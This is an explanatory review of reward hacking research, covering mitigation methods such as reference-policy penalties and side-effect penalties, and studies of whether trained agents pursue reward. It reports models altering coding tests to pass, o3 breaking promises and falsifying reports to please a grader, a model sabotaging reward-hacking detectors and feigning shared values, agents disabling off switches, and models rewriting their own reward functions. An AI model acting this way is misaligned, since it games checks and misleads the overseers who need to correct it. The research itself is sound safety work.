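Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose it considers weights of +10, 0 and −10 equally likely for each square of lava, and each square of dirt is worth −1. The direct route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route, which has an expected score of −4, compared with −10 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each square by the worst of the plausible weights. The direct route then scores −4 − 20 = −24, so the robot takes the detour.

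They tested this in small grid worlds with no lava in the original environment and 5% lava in the new one. The robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. It still did so when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

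Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead of avoiding them. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method also requires the agent to know the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under each of them. Working out that behaviour means solving a planning problem for every alternative, which is feasible in a small grid but takes a lot of computation elsewhere. The experiments also assumed that the intended reward was a weighted sum of features the robot could measure.

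### Staying near known behaviour

A designer may already have a policy that works acceptably, such as ordinary human driving. In the traffic simulation where agents learned to block a highway ramp, average speed is a reasonable proxy under ordinary driving because fast traffic usually means short commutes. This no longer holds when cars stop on the ramp forever, which human drivers hardly ever do.

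*Correlated Proxies*, which defines reward hacking as doing worse than such a reference policy, also proposes a penalty to prevent it. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the intended reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent maximises

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the agent's visits depart from the reference policy's:

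χ² = Σ (agent's share of visits)² / (reference policy's share of visits) − 1

The sum runs over all pairs of states and actions, and discounting gives later steps less weight in both the shares and the average reward. Dividing by the reference policy's share heavily penalizes a policy for spending much time in situations that were rare under the reference policy.

Suppose that under human driving, traffic flows freely 49.5% of the time, is congested 49.5% of the time, and speeds past a blocked ramp 1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these situations are 1, −1 and 1.5, but the intended rewards are 1, −1 and −5. The correlation between proxy and intended rewards is still 0.82 because blocked ramps are so rare.

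| Behaviour | Proxy | Intended reward | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Traffic always flows | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Ramp always blocked | 1.5 | −5 | 5.76 | −4.26 |

Without the penalty, the agent blocks the ramp. The penalty makes keeping traffic flowing score much better, but if the agent can produce any mixture of the three situations, the best mixture still has a blocked ramp about 3% of the time.

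The accompanying theorem guarantees that any policy with a higher penalised score than the reference policy also has a higher intended reward, but not that such a policy exists.

Many methods penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy's actions instead of from the states that policy visits. This can fail when small departures accumulate. In an insulin simulation, the proxy reward was the cost of treatment and the intended objective was the patient's health. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

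The table gives the median intended reward in four environments, with the traffic and insulin values in thousands. In the tomato world, a robot should water plants but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
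| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented hacking in all four environments. In the traffic and insulin simulations, it also improved on the reference policy by about 85% as much as training on the intended reward did, but in the pandemic simulation by only 11% as much. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer could expect, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest intended reward, which a designer could not measure in practice.

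### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but consider every intended reward consistent with it. Their agent chooses the policy that does best under the worst of these rewards. If p is the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the guaranteed improvement over that policy is

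r E[p] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[p]²)

In the traffic example, the result guarantees that keeping traffic flowing beats human driving by at least 0.66 standard deviations of the intended reward. The bound from *Correlated Proxies* guarantees only 0.49, and the actual improvement is 0.94. The robust method is therefore less conservative than the earlier penalty under the same assumption.

In experiments on the same environments, the robust agents had better worst-case returns than agents with the earlier penalty, and comparable intended rewards. The worst-case comparison favours the robust method because that method optimises worst-case return. The comparison also leaves out runs that entered situations the reference policy never visits, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the intended reward can be.

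Part of the improvement came from a better estimate of χ². Both methods estimate it with a neural network trained to tell the agent's visits from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier work had trained this network too little, so its agents still strayed into unfamiliar states. Training the network longer made the older method more robust too.

A designer who doesn't know the intended reward can't calculate r. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin because these gave the best worst-case return. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. A lower value protects against more possible errors but makes the agent more cautious.

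They also tested a version that assumes the intended reward is a weighted sum of a known set of features. This rules out some implausible worst cases and shows which features the agent is most likely to neglect. The advantage shrank when the intended reward depended on a feature outside that known set.

Both methods also depend on the reference policy. If that policy drives badly, an agent can outperform it and still drive badly. The penalty also discourages a clever but legitimate route that the reference policy never uses, just as it discourages an exploit.

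### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning sign. The agent learns several separate estimates of each action's value, and several annotators rate the reward. It then chooses actions by the score

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the average estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement among the agent's own estimates and σ_h is the disagreement among the annotators. The numbers λ, α and β set how much each kind of disagreement counts.

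The experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, so the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action worth 8 with a total disagreement of 2 scores 8/3 = 2.67. An action worth 5 with a total disagreement of 0.4 scores 5/1.4 = 3.57, so the agent prefers the second action.

The formula has the opposite effect on losses. If the two values are −8 and −5, the scores become −2.67 and −3.57, and the agent prefers the action that is both worse and less certain. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

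Singha tested the method in grid worlds where some squares were traps that gave proxy reward but counted against the intended objective. On a 10 × 10 grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with 274 times for the cautious agent. The average proxy reward was 165.87 for the standard agent and 1.23 for the cautious one. Some drop is desirable, because most of the standard agent's reward came from traps.

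On a 6 × 6 grid, the average return under the intended reward rose from −19.8 to −4.0. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching a trap or the goal would also score −4.0, since the reward for each step is −0.1. The method kept the agent out of traps, but this score is little evidence that the agent completed the task.

Measuring disagreement helped little unless the agent also discounted for it. Trap visits on this grid fell from 16.2 to 13.5 when the agent estimated both its own disagreement and the annotators' without discounting for either, and to about zero when it discounted for both. Discounting for only its own disagreement left 4 visits, and discounting for only the annotators' left 9.

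The annotators were simulated, and this made the problem much easier. One of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the disagreement showed where the traps were. Singha assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where uncertainty is high, but this fails when all the annotators make the same mistake. For example, if a robot sweeps dirt under a rug, they may all agree that the floor looks clean.

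### Penalising known exploits

A designer who knows which actions would exploit a flawed reward can penalise them directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 × 5 world to test this, with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry one piece at a time to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, while the intended reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

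Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. A policy that always covered dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and no deliveries, while an honest policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. The sensor therefore gave almost no reason to prefer honest work, which takes longer.

The trained robots used a single layout. The second robot received a penalty of 1 for every piece of dirt it covered, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Its training subtracted twice these penalties from the reward.

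| | Proxy reward only | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy score | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

In this world, the cost measures the gap between the two rewards exactly. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip, so

increase in proxy score = deliveries + cost

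If the designer stops the robot whenever its cost reaches a limit K, the number of deliveries can't fall more than K below the increase in the proxy score. Osei proved this but trained the robot with the ordinary penalty, which doesn't guarantee it. The second robot's proxy score rose by 3 but it made 2 deliveries, so it must have ended the run holding a piece of dirt. Osei nevertheless describes its policy as free of abandonment.

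Besides the penalty, the robot had demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, and it trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, new experience gradually replaced the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its performance fell back towards that of the robot without the penalty. The penalty made cheating unattractive, but the robot apparently needed the demonstrations to learn the longer honest route.

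A penalty also can't replace a reward for the task, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty alone never succeeded at the task, whatever the random starting conditions.

Osei's result applies to one layout and to two exploits the designer already knew about. A robot that learned to block the sensor would receive no penalty, and the equation would no longer hold.

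### Penalising side effects

It is hard to list everything an agent should leave alone. A reward with no term for a vase gives the same score whether the vase is intact or broken, so an agent will break the vase to save one step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, a penalty that doesn't require such a list.

They start from the observation that damage usually interferes with many possible goals. Spilling paint makes it harder to achieve any goal that requires a clean floor, and the goal the designer really had in mind may be one of them. The agent therefore learns how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and pays for actions that change this ability:

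penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, wait)

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, with values of 10, 8 and 6 if the agent waits. Breaking the vase would change them to 10, 2 and 6. The penalty is 6 and the sum of the waiting values is 24, so with λ = 0.67 the agent's reward falls by 0.67 × 6/24, or about 0.17. The agent walks round the vase unless breaking it would bring more than that in extra reward.

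The effect of a side-effect penalty depends on what the present is compared with. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the robot never acted, the vase would be broken in that world, so the rescued vase counts as a lasting side effect. The robot can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

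They also penalise both gains and losses in ability. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any reward, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

In five small grid worlds, the full method achieved the best outcome every time, while a standard agent did so in only two. In the other three, the standard agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full method had a perfect model of each world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model also disabled the off switch, because it compared one action with only one moment of waiting and so missed most of the delayed effect.

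The agents normally used 30 random auxiliary rewards, though five were enough in the crate world. This suggests that an agent's ability to pursue one goal is often related to its ability to pursue others, at least in these worlds.

Too large a penalty prevents the agent from completing its task. Reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the sum it was divided by, and the scaled penalty was 1. With that penalty weighted by λ, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 − λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. The method also discourages tasks whose goal is a large change, such as demolishing a wall.

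*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applies the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which side effects can spread over time. Learning values for many random rewards would take too much experience there, so the agent used one auxiliary reward derived from its own exploration. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) identifies three remaining limits of the original method. It must compute the best achievable values for each auxiliary reward, it gives no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety, and it gives no guarantee about how often violations will occur.

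### What the designer still has to get right

| Method | What has to be right | What the agent may give up | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The reward's effect in the original environment, and the list of possible intended rewards | Unfamiliar opportunities | Grid worlds |
| Staying near a reference policy | The reference policy, and the proxy's correlation with the intended reward | Good strategies that the reference policy rarely uses | Simulators, a grid world and a language model |
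| Discounting uncertain rewards | Disagreement wherever the reward is wrong | Good rewards that are hard to estimate | Grid worlds and simulated walking robots |
| Penalising known exploits | The list of exploits | Legitimate uses of the penalised actions | One 5 × 5 grid |
| Attainable utility preservation | A safe way to wait, and the size of the penalty | Tasks that require large changes | Small grid worlds, then a game |

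Staying near a reference policy has the strongest evidence, because its tests included detailed simulators in which agents had learned to exploit the proxy. The results for inverse reward design and the cleaning robot come only from toy settings. They show that the methods can work when their assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold elsewhere.

A cautious agent also needs a safe fallback. In most of the grid worlds, it could stand still or take a longer route without losing much. A car on a motorway can't safely stop whenever the road surface looks unfamiliar, so attainable utility preservation would need a default other than waiting. Ordinary driving is a more sensible default there, if the designer has a policy that drives well enough to serve as the reference.

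## Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

Using a flawed reward cautiously helps only if the reward determines what the agent tries to do. Some agents are designed to maximise their reward by planning with the reward function. Most trained agents have no access to the reward function, and a learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust them. An agent trained this way may aim at something else, even if the reward measures success perfectly.

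### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

Many learning algorithms, including common ones for language models, adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters, θ, after each action by

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is a small step size, G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. The return sets only how far the parameters move. The change strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to the action.

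Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for picking up a piece of litter, and currently does so 20% of the time. Its policy has one adjustable number for this choice, the log-odds of picking up the litter. If the step size α is 0.1, a single success raises the probability to 21.3%. After many successes the robot nearly always picks up litter, though it may have no internal representation of reward.

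If we add a button that delivers a reward of 100, a planner that knows the reward function and what the button does will press it at the first opportunity. The 100 doesn't affect the trained robot until it presses the button, because the 100 doesn't enter the formula before then. But if the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing the button, a single accidental press raises that chance to about 96%.

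Theorems guaranteeing that a learner will find the best policy usually assume that it keeps trying every action in every state. A physical robot can't do that, and some actions would destroy it.

### Three views of what training produces

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the researcher Alex Turner argued that people had mistaken reinforcement for a goal. By his definition, an agent optimises reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He expected that deep reinforcement learning would generally not produce such agents.

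One of his reasons is that a robot picking up litter is processing information about litter, so training strengthens those computations. Training also favours anything that regularly accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is always red, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. A robot that already cares about litter also has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

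*When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts this argument with a reply by the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is clearly right about planners that search for actions with the highest reward. For other agents, the case for reward-seeking is that it is useful across many tasks. An agent that works out what each task rewards can do well at both picking up litter and coding, whereas a habit of picking up litter is useless for coding. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that reward is a simple goal that an agent can pursue without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that thinking explicitly about reward might also help an agent discover good strategies sooner.

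The case for expecting a trained agent to pursue its reward is stronger for language models, because they learn about rewards and training from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022, and he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also points out that writing the expected test outputs into code is an unintended way for a model to pass, and doesn't show that the model values the reward signal itself.

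Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) take a third view in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that training selects behaviour, and that several different aims can lead to the same highly rewarded behaviour.

| Aim | Why it earns reward in training | Likely behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something closely tied to it | The agent pursues it directly | Probably continues to do what seems to be rewarded |
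| A long-term goal that requires influence | Scoring well lets the agent keep its influence | Seeks power when it can |
| A mixture of narrower aims | Each aim works for some of the tasks | Depends on the mixture |

In a simple model, training favors one aim over another only when the two earn different rewards. Suppose each round of training multiplies an aim's influence by the reward it earns, and the intended aim starts with 99 times the influence of reward-seeking. If both always earn 1, the ratio stays at 99. If flawed tests give the intended aim only 0.9 while reward-seeking still earns 1, reward-seeking catches up after 44 rounds. Real training is messier, but a flawed reward still works against the intended aim, and even a correct reward can leave an unintended aim in place.

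Mallen and Shlegeris therefore also consider which aims an agent is likely to have before selection. Simple aims may be easier for a network to learn, and there are many more possible long-term goals than versions of reward-seeking. Current models also stay fairly close to the behaviour they learned from text, partly because they never try some of the strategies that would earn more reward. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that their account omits the important possibility that an agent revises its aims by reflecting on them.

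Developers could tell some of these aims apart by credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward would accept. A model that seeks lasting influence might refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. A model with the intended aim might also refuse.

### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

The best-known evidence that an accurate reward can produce the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

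Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. It differs from reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward, because these agents scored badly on a correct one. During training, going right had earned them exactly the same reward as getting the coin.

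The researchers also built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, to check whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall. However, its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The part of the agent that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

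In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward could not have determined whether they pursued colour or shape, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But a designer has to know which goals the training should distinguish. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally that any training that fails to distinguish between two goals may produce the wrong one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement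 Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue in new mazes.

These experiments show that training an agent on a reward does not automatically make that reward its goal. They are much weaker evidence about whether a language model will aim at reward, because the CoinRun agents had no way to detect that they were in training.

### Do language models follow the grader?

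A model that pursues helping its users behaves the same as one that pursues a high score, as long as helping users earns the high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers.

In one experiment, two copies of a model were each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed. The first copy should be less honest than the second if the model follows the grader, and more honest if it follows the leaders.

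The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its assignment only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
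|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also falsified reports far more readily when it believed that the grader rewarded this. In harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, the model increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of users and company leaders as training went on. The way it resolved conflicts between users, leaders and invented European laws changed comparatively little, so the late version had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read.

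Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. On short programming tasks, reversing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's use of a certain style by 33 percentage points and the retrained model's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

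This is good evidence that some models' behaviour depends on what they think the grader rewards, and that reinforcement learning can increase that dependence. However, the trend over time comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being retrained. The broken promise doesn't meet Turner's definition, because breaking it both completed the task and earned the reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an aim of performing well in training and evaluations.

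### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used invented documents or instructions to teach a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program before the tests ran or returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training where these tricks worked.

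The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways that had never earned reward. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that described the hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Preventing the hacking also reduced the wider misbehaviour, as did more varied safety training.

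The actions and rewards were much the same with and without the extra line, so the reward function can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating against its developers' wishes strengthens a general tendency to behave badly, while a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions. This fits the view of reward as reinforcement, since the effect of a reward depended on how the model interpreted its action.

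Later attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour varied widely. One small model, Olmo 7B, framed an innocent colleague in 65% of runs on one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions. Inoculation had no clear benefit.

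Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to hack rewards led to almost no wider misbehavior. They taught their two models no tricks beforehand, but the models discovered a wide range of them, including replacing system programs with fakes that always reported success. Even a prompt that called reward hacking "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable" during training did not make the resulting models misbehave more widely. The researchers think the models learned a collection of tricks without coming to see themselves as cheats. The models also often gave up after one failed trick in an unfamiliar environment, which counts against a strong general drive for reward.

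Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, did reproduce the spread, using Llama 3.3 70B and tasks that no honest program could pass. Inoculation also reduced misbehaviour to about the level of models that had never learned to hack. They then tried to provide the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards, the model spoke more favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without training on the documents.

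Jose and Stastny suggest that the model had learned to link cheating with bad character from far more text, and that the documents changed what it said without breaking that link. So the spread occurs in some models, but nobody can yet predict when from the reward and the tasks alone. Inoculation also leaves the hacking in place, and Højmark and colleagues caution that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour.

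### Tampering with the reward signal

In a real machine, some physical process has to compute the reward and deliver it to the agent. Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied what happens when that process goes wrong in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state has a true reward, but the agent observes a possibly corrupted one:

observed reward = C(s, true reward)

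If a reward sensor sticks at its maximum in one corner of a room, an agent that learns only from observed rewards cannot tell that corner from a place where the reward really is high. Everitt and colleagues showed that ordinary learning methods do badly in this situation even under generous assumptions. Giving the agent other evidence about each state's reward helps, as does having it choose at random among states that look good enough instead of always seeking the highest observed reward.

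An agent may also cause the corruption itself. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. An ideal reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the highest reward forever, and would then care only about surviving to keep receiving it. An agent that wanted to reach a goal would also use the box if it judged success by what it observed. An agent that wanted knowledge would not, because it could learn nothing from observations it had chosen itself.

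Whether a planner has a reason to tamper with its reward function depends on how it evaluates future outcomes. Suppose the litter robot can either collect ten pieces of litter or rewrite its reward function to give 100 for doing nothing.

| Plan | Reward the robot will receive | Score under its present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Collect litter | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 100 | 0 |

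A litter-collecting robot that can rewrite its reward function will do so if it maximises the reward it will receive. If it instead uses its present reward function to choose between rewriting the function and collecting the litter, it collects the litter, since rewriting the function would leave the litter on the ground. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Everitt and colleagues with proving in 2016 that the ability to modify itself is harmless for an agent that judges futures by its present reward function.

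That agent could still cheat by changing the function's input. If the reward depends on a camera image, putting a photograph of a clean street in front of the lens also scores 10 under the present function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate problem. One of their remedies is to apply the reward function to the agent's best estimate of the actual street instead of to the image. Together, their design principles remove the incentive to tamper with either the function or its input.

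Scoring the future by the present reward function can also lead an agent to resist correction. If the designer wants to correct the function so that the robot sweeps leaves instead, and the robot foresees the change, it has a reason to prevent it because its present function gives leaves no value. Designers can avoid this by making the agent plan as if its reward function will never change, but such an agent is indifferent to changes, so it also has no reason to protect a good reward function.

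These results apply to agents whose designer can choose how they score the future, but how a trained network scores the future is uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming AI systems argues that a model that seeks reward would plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if this brought more reward. Even a model with no such aim could learn to tamper with that process if it did so by accident during training, just as a single press could teach the litter robot to keep pressing the button.

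In the main experiment on tampering in language models, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, although no earlier task had trained them to do this. They did so in fewer than 1% of runs, and neither retraining them on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The low rate is evidence that those models, at least, did not strongly want the recorded reward. But the training was artificial, and a model may leave its reward function alone because it hasn't noticed that it could change it.
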